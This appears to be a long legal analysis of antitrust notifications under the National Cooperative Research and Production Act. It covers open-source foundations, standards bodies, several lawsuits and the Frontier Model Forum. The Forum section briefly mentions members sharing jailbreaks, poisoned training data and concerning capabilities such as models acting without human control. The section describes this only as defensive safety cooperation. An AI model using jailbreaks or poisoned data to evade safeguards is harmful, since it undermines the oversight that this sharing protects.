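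The notices call each venture a "group research project," but the work may not all be research. Rust is a finished language in daily use, and a plaintiff could argue that maintaining it is production. If a court agreed, the Act's conditions on facilities and nationality would apply. Huawei's membership would then matter, though the notices give members' addresses and not their nationalities. The court would also have to decide where the "facilities" are for a program that people write all over the world. The Rust Foundation could reply that it develops and tests engineering techniques and publishes what it learns. That seems the better reading for new features, but it is less convincing for routine releases.

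### Do Linux Foundation projects routinely file?

Some Linux Foundation projects filed notifications under the act in the 2010s. The OpenDaylight Project, which wrote software for controlling computer networks, brought together companies that sell competing network equipment. Its Federal Register notice of July 1, 2013 lists 23 members, including Cisco, Juniper, Arista, Brocade, Ericsson and Huawei. The AllSeen Alliance, which worked on connecting household devices, filed in January 2014, according to the Federal Register notice of May 16, 2014. The R Consortium, which supports the statistics language R, filed in September 2015. Two other networking projects filed as well, Open Platform for NFV (Department of Justice, *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, 2015) and fd.io (Federal Register notice of November 16, 2017).

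The Cloud Foundry Foundation, whose software runs applications on cloud servers, filed instead as a standards development organization, so the Federal Register notice of May 14, 2015 describes its activities and names no members. One of the foundation's aims was to promote the "common business interests" of users, operators and providers. The agencies would learn about as little from that phrase alone as from the conferees' example of a bad description, but Cloud Foundry also named the technology it meant to standardize.

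Web searches on December 6, 2026 returned no notice for some of the Linux Foundation's most important current projects. The searches used a general web index rather than the Federal Register's own search tool, and a body can file under a legal name that differs from its public one. An entry of "No notice found" in the table therefore does not rule out a filing.

| Body | Linux Foundation project? | First notification | Latest notice found, or search result |
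|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDaylight Project | Yes | May 23, 2013 | October 31, 2017 |
| AllSeen Alliance | Yes | January 29, 2014 | May 16, 2014 |
| Cloud Foundry Foundation | Yes | April 16, 2015 | May 14, 2015 |
| OpenJS Foundation | Yes | August 17, 2015 | March 26, 2026 |
| R Consortium | Yes | September 15, 2015 | May 13, 2022 |
| Open Platform for NFV | Yes | Not established | September 29, 2015 |
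| fd.io Project | Yes | Not established | November 16, 2017 |
| Rust Foundation | No | April 14, 2022 | June 22, 2026 |
| Bytecode Alliance Foundation | No | April 20, 2022 | June 22, 2026 |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Yes | None found | Search for "Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act Agentic AI Foundation", December 6, 2026: no notice |
| PyTorch Foundation | Yes | None found | Search for its name with the Act's title, December 6, 2026: no notice |
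| Cloud Native Computing Foundation (home of Kubernetes) | Yes | None found | Search for "Cloud Native Computing Foundation", December 6, 2026: only Cloud Foundry's notice |
| LF AI and Data | Yes | Unknown | No search under its own name |

The organizations that have not filed are still active. The PyTorch Foundation, for example, announced nine new members in early 2026. A venture that had filed under the act would have had to report all nine.

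Legal form may explain part of the split. Five of the seven Linux Foundation filers in the table have "Inc." in their names on the notices, which suggests that each was a separate corporation. The Linux Foundation also uses directed funds, which are held inside the foundation, paid into by members, and governed by those members through a board and a charter. *The LF Networking Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, a Linux Foundation membership contract, applies this arrangement to networking projects. *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* has much the same terms for a group working on secure data processing. The last notice found for OpenDaylight, in the Federal Register of October 31, 2017, and the last for fd.io are only weeks apart. The Linux Foundation has since gathered its networking projects in the LF Networking Fund, which may be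 why the filings stopped.

The Act does not require this difference. A joint venture need not be a separate company, and members who sign a fund's contract have a written agreement they could notify. A body can also file without being a corporation. For example, the Alliance for OpenUSD Series LLC, which works on a format for 3D scenes, reported two new working groups in an April 2024 filing, according to the Federal Register.

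### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation is the most important missing name because its members include the leading AI developers. It looks after shared technology for building and connecting AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. OpenAI (2025) says it co-founded the foundation with Anthropic and the payments company Block, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and Cloudflare.

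The Agentic AI Foundation launched on December 9, 2025 with three projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. Developers had already published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer these connections, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. Block contributed goose, a program for building and running agents on the user's computer. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a simple text format for instructions to coding agents, which more than 60,000 software projects had adopted. On October 22, 2026, the foundation announced four more projects, with contributions from Alibaba, Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI, bringing the total to ten (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

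The Agentic AI Foundation began with 49 members: eight Platinum, 18 Gold and 23 Silver. In February 2026 it announced 97 more, including Huawei, Lenovo and JPMorgan Chase. Membership had reached 247 by August, after 57 organizations joined in one quarter, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs the board.

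Almost any company can join, but the terms vary by membership level. The Agentic AI Foundation limits Platinum membership to eight companies and lists it as unavailable. Platinum members pay $350,000 if they already belong to the Linux Foundation. Each has a guaranteed board seat and "direct input" on strategy, policy and the approval of new projects. A Gold member pays $200,000 and may nominate a candidate for a shared seat. A company with fewer than 100 employees can become a Silver member for $10,000, which includes the required Linux Foundation membership, but it gets no guaranteed seat.

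Suppose a small company writes a protocol that competes with MCP and asks the foundation to adopt it. The board refuses, and large customers take the refusal as a sign that MCP has won. The company can still publish its protocol, and the Linux Foundation's policy bars members from agreeing not to use it. But Anthropic, which wrote MCP, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which built it into their products, all had guaranteed seats on the board when it decided. The company might sue them all for conspiring to keep it out.

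The members could reasonably answer that a foundation can't adopt every proposal, and that a single protocol may help small developers most because they need to write only one connection. The rule of reason would also apply automatically, provided the activity fits the Act's definition. Designing and testing a protocol together should fit, but section 2(b) would exclude an agreement to support no other protocol.

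The ban on discussing unreleased products may be the hardest rule to keep here. An OpenAI engineer who proposes a change to MCP may want it for a product that OpenAI has not announced. If the engineer explains why the change is urgent, Anthropic could learn what OpenAI plans to sell and when. Engineers can describe the technical need without mentioning the product, but competitors who know the field well will often guess what it is.

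With no notification, every member, even the smallest Silver member, would risk treble damages if a competitor sued. The 90-day period for an ordinary first filing has also passed. It ended on March 9, 2026, if the founders signed their agreement on the day of the announcement. Late publication could explain the missing notice only if a filing made by that date was still unpublished at the time of the December search, almost nine months later. The Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Preparedness Consortium had a delay of that length. It filed on April 10, 2025, and its notice appeared in the Federal Register on January 2, 2026. But MLCommons never waited more than 95 days for a notice to appear. The founders could also have filed under another name, but it seems more likely that they did not file.

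The Agentic AI Foundation's structure supports the same conclusion. Machine Herald's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation to Govern MCP* (2026) calls it a directed fund. The article is an AI-written news report and therefore a weak source, but the foundation's own terms are consistent with it. Members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, as in the networking fund, and a charter governs their benefits.

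### Risk, insurance or habit

If the risk of a lawsuit determined who files, the Agentic AI Foundation would be among the likeliest to file, because its members compete for the same customers and control a protocol that other companies can hardly avoid. OpenDaylight fits this explanation well, since network equipment makers had a lot to lose from software that could work with anyone's hardware. Rust is a poor fit because few companies would obviously lose sales over a decision about a programming language.

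Amazon, Google and Microsoft each belong to both filing and non-filing bodies. Amazon companies, for example, appear in the notices of MLCommons, Rust, Bytecode and OpenJS, and an Amazon manager chairs the Agentic AI Foundation. The companies' lawyers evidently don't consider a notification essential, since the companies could refuse to join without one and haven't. The decision to file therefore probably rests with each foundation and its advisers.

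Filing takes little effort, which explains why a foundation keeps doing it once it has started. OpenJS wrote to both agencies in March 2026 to report one new member, which makes sense only if the letter takes little time. The letter preserves the limit on damages for Socket and every other member. The same reasoning applies to PyTorch and the Agentic AI Foundation, which already have lists of their members. With 57 new members in a quarter, the Agentic AI Foundation would have more names to check, and under the conferees' reading one omission could remove everyone's protection. That risk is hardly a reason to forgo protection altogether, since good records would reduce it.

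Habit explains more of the pattern. The filings by OpenDaylight, Node.js, Rust and Bytecode span nine years, and all four end their lists of aims with the same clause, allowing other activities "as may from time to time be appropriate". The Global Synchronizer Foundation, a blockchain body now called the Canton Foundation, used nearly the same words in the Federal Register notice of October 11, 2024. OpenDaylight and Bytecode also both promise to "support and maintain policies set by the Board". Rust and Bytecode filed within a week of each other. The lawyers seem to use a common template and file a notification whenever they set up a new corporation.

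The wording could also have come from the foundations' bylaws. Foundations often copy their bylaws from older foundations, and a lawyer preparing a notification might paste in the purpose clause. Several law firms could then produce identical text without sharing a view on filing. The notices don't name the lawyers, and the letters to the agencies, which would show who sent them, are confidential.

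Habit also explains the filings of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an incorporated group of companies that sell tools for building AI systems. It first filed in January 2022 and sent two supplemental notifications by June, at intervals of 75 and 78 days, according to the Federal Register notice of August 1, 2022. The seven members added in the June filing include Hewlett Packard Enterprise and startups such as Fiddler AI. They had no obvious reason to fear a lawsuit more than the Agentic AI Foundation's members do, but they had the act's protection because someone at the alliance or its law firm sent the notifications.

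## The Open Group: two ways to notify, and a lawsuit against its predecessor

The Open Group, a consortium that writes standards for business and defense computing, first notified the agencies on April 21, 1997, earlier than any of the open-source foundations. Its updates are long because its membership changes quickly. The Federal Register notice of February 6, 2024 lists 35 new members and 27 departures, and the notice of October 11, 2024 lists 28 more new members, 33 departures and two name changes. The new members in those two notices include Palantir's government business, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, Cargill, Nagoya University, the Pentagon's standards office, and companies from Shanghai and Beijing.

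The notices for two better-known standards bodies list no members. ASTM International writes standards for materials and manufactured products, and the IEEE, a professional society of engineers, writes them for electrical and computing equipment. The Federal Register notice of April 21, 2025 covers the standards projects that ASTM began between December 20, 2024 and February 17, 2025, and refers readers to a list on ASTM's website. The IEEE's notice of February 3, 2025 reports 51 new standards and 17 revisions. The 2004 amendments gave existing standards organizations until September 20 of that year to file. ASTM first filed on September 15 and the IEEE on September 17.

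The notices differ because the Act has one form of notification for joint ventures and another for standards development organizations. The form a body uses largely determines whether participating companies get any protection.

### Whom each form protects

A joint venture's notification protects every member, so a plaintiff gains nothing by suing a rich member instead of the venture.

For a standards organization, the limit applies to claims against the organization itself. The companies whose engineers write the standard are in a different position. Under section 4(e) in the U.S. Code, the limit does not change the liability of anyone who meets all three of these conditions:

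1. The person took part directly in the standards work, or sent an employee or agent, and a court has found an antitrust violation in that work.
2. The person is not a full-time employee of the standards organization.
3. The person, or the person's employer, is in a line of business that is likely to benefit directly from the work.

A chip company that sends an engineer to an IEEE committee can easily meet all three conditions, and so can the engineer. The IEEE's own staff do not meet the second. A professor with no stake in the product does not meet the third. It is less clear that the professor gets the limit, though, because section 4(a) mentions only claims against the organization.

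Suppose three phone makers use their seats on a standards committee to harm a small supplier, which loses $30 million. If the committee belongs to a standards organization that has notified the agencies, the supplier can recover $30 million plus interest from the organization, but $90 million from the phone makers. If the phone makers had notified the agencies of a joint venture, and the Act covered the same conduct, they would owe $30 million plus interest.

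The 2004 amendments also apply the rule of reason differently to standards organizations and to the companies that take part in their work. The rule applies automatically to a standards organization, as it does to a joint venture. But section 108 of the amending law, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, preserves "the existing standard" for the companies, so a plaintiff can still argue that their conduct was illegal per se.

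Congress explained the distinction in its findings by noting that standards organizations have little money to defend themselves and gain nothing from an antitrust violation in their committees. A phone maker, by contrast, may gain a great deal by keeping a competitor's technology out of a standard.

| | Joint venture | Standards development organization |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for first filing | 90 days after a written agreement to form the venture | 90 days after a standards activity begins |
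| What it must disclose | Every party, and the venture's nature and objectives | Its name, its main place of business, and documents showing the nature and scope of the activity |
| Later filings | Every change in membership, within 90 days | New activities and significant changes, if it wants protection for them |
| Who gets detrebling | The parties | The organization, but not participants with a business interest |
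| Examples | The Open Group, MLCommons, Rust Foundation | ASTM, IEEE, Cloud Foundry Foundation |

### Why The Open Group lists its members

In 1997 The Open Group could only notify as a joint venture, because Congress did not create the form for standards organizations until 2004. It has kept the joint venture form since then. This makes sense for a consortium of companies, because a plaintiff who wants a large award will usually sue a member such as an oil company or a defense contractor before the consortium itself. The Cloud Foundry Foundation filed as a standards organization, which gave little protection to the companies that paid for it.

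The Open Group might not qualify for the standards form anyway. The 2004 findings describe bodies that notify everyone affected, let them take part, prevent any one group from dominating, and hear appeals. A consortium whose biggest members control its decisions could fail to meet those conditions.

If The Open Group counts as a standards development organization, a plaintiff could argue that its members take part in "standards development activity", and that section 4(e) therefore removes their protection even though the consortium filed as a joint venture. Section 108 is a good answer to this argument because it provides that the 2004 amendments do not alter the treatment of participants "under existing law", and by then The Open Group's members had been parties to a joint venture notification for seven years. No court appears to have considered the question.

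To protect its members, The Open Group has to publish their names and keep the list current, and it may have reported some changes late. Its filings of January 16 and August 21, 2024 came 109 and 111 days after the filings before them. Any change in the first 18 days of the earlier gap, or the first 20 days of the later one, missed the 90-day deadline. Each filing listed about 60 arrivals and departures, so if these came at a steady rate, roughly ten in each were late. Under the conferees' reading, one late report of a new member was enough to suspend every member's protection.

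ASTM avoids this problem, since a project it forgot to report should lose only its own protection. ASTM would also struggle to use the joint venture form, because it would have to report each volunteer who joined or left a committee, and Congress found that standards bodies rely on thousands of volunteers.

### Addamax sues the Open Software Foundation

The Open Group is usually said to have formed in 1996, when the Open Software Foundation merged with X/Open, another consortium concerned with the Unix operating system. The Open Group's 2024 notices do not mention the foundation, and they trace The Open Group's protection only to 1997. The foundation matters here because it faced one of the few lawsuits against a venture that had notified the agencies. The suit grew out of a competitor's supplier problem.

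AT&T invented Unix and at first licensed it freely. In the late 1980s it tightened its terms and began to work closely with Sun Microsystems. Other computer makers said they feared that AT&T would establish a single version and shut out their own. In May 1988 a group of them formed the Open Software Foundation to write an alternative. According to the District of Massachusetts' *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation, Inc.* (1995), eight manufacturers, including Hewlett-Packard, Digital and IBM, became sponsors and kept all the votes. The foundation also had about 350 non-voting members.

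Addamax was a small company that made security software for Unix. The company wanted its software to earn a government security rating called B-1, which mattered mainly to government buyers. In November 1989 the foundation asked Addamax and a competitor, SecureWare, to bid for the security component of its new system. It chose SecureWare on December 22.

Addamax sued the foundation, Hewlett-Packard and Digital in April 1991. It alleged that the foundation had rigged the contest, citing an internal document that named SecureWare months before either company had bid. It also alleged that the sponsors were using the foundation as a buyers' cartel. Addamax's president said a foundation representative told him not to expect more than "six figures", far less than the software had cost to develop. Addamax argued that a supplier could hardly refuse, because the sponsors' choice would become the industry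 standard and the loser's product would be obsolete.

### What the courts decided

Chief Judge Joseph Tauro threw out the per se claims in 1995 but allowed the rest of the case to continue. He reasoned that companies that buy together often save money, and that the effects of a common standard on the computer industry were too hard to predict for a court to condemn the foundation without a full inquiry.

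The defendants had argued that the foundation made its own decisions and could not conspire with itself. Tauro answered that competitors do not gain immunity by calling their agreement a joint venture. Documents before him showed that Hewlett-Packard managers had held a "Beat Sun" meeting, and a foundation memo described the sponsors as wanting a "hammer, axe or two-by-four" to use on the competition. Other evidence suggested that the sponsors had announced the foundation partly to make customers hesitate before buying from Sun.

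The parties then agreed to hold the trial on damages first. For that purpose only, Tauro assumed that the defendants had broken the law, and Addamax had to prove that the violation had materially harmed it. Addamax claimed more than $50 million.

Addamax failed to prove its case in *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation, Inc.* (D. Mass. 1997). The decision describes a company that was in serious trouble before the foundation chose SecureWare. Addamax had never made a profit, and it lost $2.6 million in the year ending August 1989. Its product was about a year late, had only nine customers and never received the B-1 rating. It originally charged $600,000 up front for a license, eight times AT&T's fee and twelve times SecureWare's. Judge Tauro compared the software to the Ford Edsel, a famous commercial failure, and awarded no damages.

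In *Addamax Corporation v. Open Software* (1998), the First Circuit upheld the result. It agreed that the per se rule seldom fits a joint venture making a new product. It added that such a venture is not automatically legal, and that a court could condemn one for creating a high risk of harm with little benefit. But even if the sponsors had forced prices down, the direct victim was SecureWare, which had sold at the low price, while Addamax had only lost a bid. By then, the case had lasted more than seven years.

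### The part the Act played

The Act had almost no effect on the case. Tauro mentioned in a footnote that the foundation had registered under it, but he relied on ordinary antitrust decisions to apply the rule of reason. He did not mention the Act in his 1997 opinion. The First Circuit noted the registration and said it had "no direct importance for the issues before us". The plaintiff won no damages, so the Act's protection against treble damages made no difference.

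If Addamax had proved its $50 million loss, the notification could have reduced its award from $150 million in treble damages to about $67 million in actual damages and interest. The lower figure assumes interest of 4 percent a year from December 1989 until the May 1997 decision.

Addamax would have had three ways to contest the limit. One was to argue that the foundation was not doing research at all. Tech Monitor reported that Addamax questioned the foundation's status under the 1984 law and called the foundation, at best, an advertising agency for products that others had developed. The foundation's head of engineering testified that he knew of no research into new products.

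Addamax's other argument on the merits would have been that the Act did not cover the foundation's production and marketing. Until 1993 the Act excluded agreements on making or marketing products, except for proprietary information that the venture had developed. In its 1988 notice, the foundation said it would produce and market software "produced through the venture", which closely follows that exception. But the foundation was assembling much of its system from components it had bought, so Addamax could have argued that a bundle of other companies' programs did not qualify.

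The dates are also puzzling. The court cites a notice from 1988, but the Federal Register notice of February 16, 1995 gives May 11, 1994 as the date of the foundation's original notification. The foundation may have reorganized and started again. If only the 1994 notification had counted, Addamax could have recovered treble damages, because it sued three years earlier. (The 1995 notice also mentions a filing from July 1994 that the Justice Department had still not published, so long delays are nothing new.)

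### Golden Bridge and TruePosition

Two later cases concern 3GPP, which sets worldwide standards for mobile phone networks. Many of its members make equipment that has to follow those standards.

Golden Bridge Technology, a member of 3GPP, had patented a way for phones to send medium-sized packets of data to a base station. In 1999, 3GPP made it an optional part of its standard. According to *Golden Bridge Technology, Inc. v. Nokia, Inc.* (E.D. Tex. 2006), Golden Bridge alleged that several companies agreed to remove the technology from the standard during an unrecorded session at a March 2005 meeting in Tokyo, to avoid paying royalties. Golden Bridge, which was not at the meeting, sued Nokia, Ericsson, Qualcomm and five other companies, but not 3GPP.

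The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Golden Bridge had relied only on the per se rule and that this rule never applies to standards. The judge refused, writing that a manufacturer can still sell a product without a trade association's seal of approval, but network equipment that doesn't follow the 3GPP standard won't connect to anything. A secret agreement to remove a technology could therefore be a per se illegal boycott. The ruling does not mention the Act.

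Golden Bridge lost a year later because it could not prove a conspiracy (Larson, 2007, *Qualcomm, Nokia, Others Cleared In Antitrust Suit*). It had sought more than $1 billion, which could have reached $3 billion after trebling, according to McKool Smith, a law firm for the defense.

If 3GPP had notified as a standards organization, the companies would have been exposed to that whole amount, because they were in the business that the standard served. A joint venture notification could have saved them up to $2 billion before interest, but even that is uncertain because section 2(b) excludes agreements that restrict the licensing of inventions from outside the venture. The members could probably have claimed protection for a technical decision to simplify the standard, but their claim would have been much weaker if they had secretly agreed not to buy licenses from Golden Bridge.

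TruePosition made equipment that uses cell towers to locate mobile phones, which helps emergency services find callers. In *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Telephone Company* (E.D. Pa. 2012), it alleged that Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent had kept its technology out of the standard for fourth-generation networks. The companies' employees chaired important 3GPP committees. TruePosition alleged that they accepted a late proposal for a competing technology, delayed the study of TruePosition's technology by three months and required it to meet tougher technical tests.

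TruePosition also sued 3GPP and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which supplied 3GPP with offices and staff, for failing to enforce the rules. Congress had this kind of case in mind in 2004, when it let standards organizations limit the damages they might owe, but not those owed by companies sued alongside them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) cited the suit as a warning to standards bodies that neglect antitrust precautions.

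The judge dismissed the first complaint in January 2012. *Telecom Cos. Can't Dodge Collusion Suit Over 4G Standards* (Flaherty, 2012) reports that he let the case against the three companies continue that August. TruePosition later settled with Ericsson and withdrew its allegations, and Ericsson paid nothing, according to Evertiq's *TruePosition and Ericsson settle antitrust litigation*. TruePosition's chief executive said the company had achieved its main aim, because 3GPP had by then fully standardized TruePosition's technology.

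### SawStop and the table saw makers

SawStop's lawsuit concerned an industry that had notified the agencies about joint safety research. The Power Tool Institute Joint Venture Project filed its notification on October 23, 2003, and the Federal Register published a notice of it. By the Federal Register notice of December 12, 2006, the project was called the Table Saw Guarding Joint Venture Project.

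SawStop wanted table saw manufacturers to license its safety technology. It sued about two dozen manufacturers and affiliated companies, alleging that the major manufacturers had agreed to boycott the technology and had manipulated a private safety standard to keep it off the market. SawStop's lawyers treated the joint venture as part of the scheme, a way for the manufacturers to avoid paying for licenses.

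A federal appeals court rejected the claims about the safety standard but let the boycott claim proceed (Justia, *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2015). That claim failed three years later because SawStop had waited too long to sue. The ruling found that SawStop already knew enough to bring its claim, so the manufacturers had not fraudulently concealed the alleged conspiracy (Justia, *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2018).

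A published notice could help defendants in a dispute like this. A competitor can learn from it that its rivals are working together and on what, though the notice doesn't reveal a secret boycott. The competitor may then find it harder to explain why it did not investigate sooner.

### Why the limit has left so little trace in court

Searches found no decision in which a court applied or refused to apply detrebling. One online edition of the U.S. Code lists six decisions related to the Act, including two of the Addamax opinions, the 2018 SawStop ruling, and a 1987 government case against Western Electric, in which a limit on private damages could not have mattered. The list is incomplete, and web searches miss many trial court rulings, so a decision on detrebling may exist.

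| Case | Defendants | Outcome | Did a notification decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addamax | The foundation and two sponsors | No damages, because the defendants did not cause the losses | No |
| Golden Bridge | Eight companies | Dismissed in 2007 for lack of proof of a conspiracy | No |
| TruePosition | Three companies and two standards bodies | Settled with Ericsson, which paid nothing | No |
| SawStop | Saw manufacturers and affiliates | Claims about the safety standard dismissed, boycott claim brought too late | No |

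No damages award appears in any of these cases, so there was nothing for a notification to limit.

Detrebling could also prevent lawsuits, which would leave no record at all. Suppose a supplier has lost $3 million and has a 20 percent chance of winning. If it loses, it will have spent $1 million on lawyers, and if it wins, the defendants will pay them. With treble damages, the lawsuit is worth $1 million on average to the supplier:

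0.2 × $9 million − 0.8 × $1 million = $1 million

With actual damages only, and leaving interest aside, the supplier should expect to lose $200,000:

0.2 × $3 million − 0.8 × $1 million = −$0.2 million

A notification would stop this supplier from suing, but it did not stop Addamax or SawStop, perhaps because they had more at stake. Addamax claimed more than $50 million, and a claim that large can be worth bringing for actual damages alone.

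Settlements could also hide the effect, because a defendant facing $30 million instead of $90 million can offer less, and the parties may never ask a judge to rule on the notification. But money isn't always the main issue. TruePosition wanted its technology in the standard, and a limit on damages would not have helped Ericsson answer that demand.

The most likely explanation is that private plaintiffs rarely get as far as damages. They have to prove an agreement, show that it harmed competition and caused their own losses, and sue in time. The judge in Addamax's case assumed a violation, but Addamax still recovered nothing. Four cases are too few to establish a success rate, especially since nobody can count the suits that were never filed.

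A small risk can justify a filing when the possible award is large. If the Golden Bridge defendants had faced a 1 percent chance of losing the full $3 billion, and a notification had covered their conduct, detrebling would have been worth about $20 million to them before interest.

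## The Frontier Model Forum: why a safety body may not file

The members of the Frontier Model Forum compete for the same customers and have a standing arrangement to exchange confidential information. Any of them could pay a very large damages award. Yet no notice for the Forum has turned up in the Federal Register.

### What the Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026 that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations and that it has a policy against lobbying (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

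The Forum works mainly on the risk that AI could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In a submission to the White House science office, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) said its working groups develop shared views of how such an attack might happen, how to test a model for the danger and how to reduce it. The Frontier Model Forum website lists five of these groups, on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and labs' frameworks for managing severe risks. A separate AI Safety Fund pays for independent research.

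On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced an agreement under which members may share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. All six members have signed it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, dated February 16, 2026, lists what the agreement covers:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Members can share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and examples of poisoned training data.
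- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share information about who is attacking and how.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with a biological weapon or acting without human control.

Members have exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance on prompts that could serve either a legitimate biologist or a terrorist. It next plans to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier labs.

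Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) said that very few details of the exchange were public. The update adds examples but no figures. It attributes antitrust compliance to the Forum's "legal and technical infrastructure" and does not mention a notification.

### The search for a notice

The only evidence that the Forum has not filed is one web search on December 6, 2026, for its name and the Act's title. The search returned the MLCommons notice published in the Federal Register on January 2, 2026, but nothing for the Forum. Like the searches for the open-source foundations, it did not use the Federal Register's own search tool.

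Four other bodies bring AI companies together on safety, security or open development. Nobody has yet run the same search for them, so the table marks them as not searched.

| Body | What it is | Notice under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety body with six large AI developers as members | None found, December 6, 2026 |
| Partnership on AI | Nonprofit whose partners include companies, universities and charities | Unknown, no search under its name |
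| Coalition for Secure AI | Industry project on AI security, hosted by the standards organization OASIS Open | Unknown, no search under its name |
| AI Alliance | Group of companies and universities, started by IBM and Meta, that supports open AI development | Unknown, no search under its name |
| NIST AI Consortium | Research group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency | Unknown, no search under its name |

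These searches turn up some false leads. The title of PRIA's machine-written summary, *AI Alliance Adds Global Players, Ditches Others Quietly*, wrongly suggests that the AI Alliance filed. The summary describes a filing of October 30, 2025 and has the document number of the MLCommons notice. The AI Infrastructure Alliance, which filed in 2022, is a different organization from the AI Alliance.

The Federal Register carries NIST's own announcement about its consortium. A notice under the Act would be a separate document from the Justice Department. NIST started the group in 2023 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium and gave it its present name on May 29, 2026 (NIST, 2026). More than 280 organizations have taken part, and each new member must sign a research agreement with NIST. A search for filings by the Coalition for Secure AI should also cover its host, OASIS Open,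 since a host's filings can include its projects.

The Forum most likely did not file, but the missing notice does not prove it. The Forum may have sent a notification and withdrawn it before publication. The members may also have filed for the information exchange alone, under a name without the word "Forum." Or the Justice Department may be late in publishing the notice. If the members signed the agreement on the day they announced it, they had until June 26, 2025 to file, and the notice was due by July 26. By the date of the search it would have been more than 16 months overdue, a far longer delay than for any filer described so far.

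### Does safety work lack a suitable agreement?

There is no known public explanation from the Forum. Outsiders have published only one of the possible reasons, which is that safety work among AI companies seldom rests on the kind of written agreement the Act requires. They made this argument about AI companies in general, not to explain the Forum's conduct. The other reasons below are inferred from the text of the Act and how other groups have filed.

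In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security in August 2026, Schnabel and Crane describe a researcher who discovers a flaw that probably affects other companies' models too. The researcher needs to call a counterpart at a competitor before an attacker finds the same flaw. But antitrust analysis depends heavily on the facts, so the company's lawyers cannot approve such calls in advance, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask. A formal contract will often not help, so Schnabel and Crane conclude that notification "will generally not be available". They also reject Justice Department business review letters and FTC advisory opinions, because both often take months.

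Schnabel and Crane have a stake in this conclusion. They developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, and they support a 2026 bill that would give companies stronger protection than the Act does. If a notification already solved the problem, Congress would have less reason to pass the bill.

The Act requires a written agreement to form a venture, but not a separate contract for each exchange within it. Two engineers on the Rust project can settle a technical question without signing anything, because their employers have already joined the foundation. MLCommons admits new members all year, many of them individuals, and reports them afterward in batches. The Forum's own members signed one agreement in 2025 and have since used it to share jailbreaks and threat reports with each other.

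Speed also matters less than it seems, because a notification can protect earlier conduct. Companies can sign a short agreement and start talking the same day, before they file. An injured competitor would have to sue within about four months of the agreement to avoid that protection, and Addamax took 16 months to sue.

Schnabel and Crane are right about companies that have no agreement. SpaceXAI does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any startup. If a researcher at a startup calls OpenAI about a new jailbreak, the two companies have no written agreement that they could file. They could sign one, but a startup warning ten developers would need ten agreements or one that all ten accept. A small company is unlikely to organize that during an emergency.

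Their argument is better supported by what the lawyers worry about. A company lawyer asked to approve a call mostly wants to know whether it is legal. A notification doesn't settle that, and only reduces the damages the company could owe if it loses a private suit. The agencies also offer less guidance than they used to. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, and by August 2026 they had issued nothing for AI.

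Other lawyers think the companies already have more freedom than they use. In September 2026, Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes offer different degrees of protection and leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets, told the agencies that they should ordinarily judge coordination on safety testing under the rule of reason, which it said would be consistent with the Act. Felstead wants the agencies to say so in new guidance, and also argued for this in Lawfare.

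The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts a harder question, about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most still opposed a special exemption, but several wanted guidance from the agencies, and two suggested business review letters. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies, which suggests that Schnabel and Crane's complaint about delay is common.

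AI companies sometimes cooperate directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Companies that can plan a joint exercise like this can also sign a two-page agreement and send a letter. Notification is therefore available for organized work, including most of what the Forum does, though not for a sudden call between strangers, so "generally" is an overstatement.

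### Is it too late to file?

The Forum may have missed the deadlines to file. The 90-day filing period for a venture formed in 2023 ended that year or soon after, and the period for the information exchange probably ended in June 2025. The Act does not provide for a late first filing.

A missed deadline would explain why the Forum cannot file today for its original agreement, but not why it did not file in time. Its members knew about the Act. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had all been named in other ventures' notices before 2025, and Google and Microsoft helped found MLCommons, which filed in its first year.

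The deadline is also easy to restart for new work, because it runs from the written agreement that forms a venture. If the Forum's members signed an agreement for a new project, such as a shared laboratory for testing models, they would have another 90 days to notify the agencies of it. The planned exchange with outside companies might also get a new deadline if it has its own agreement. If the outside companies only signed the existing agreement, a court could treat them as late additions to a venture that never filed. Replacing an old agreement with an identical one to restart the deadline would be riskier, since a plaintiff could argue that no new venture had formed.

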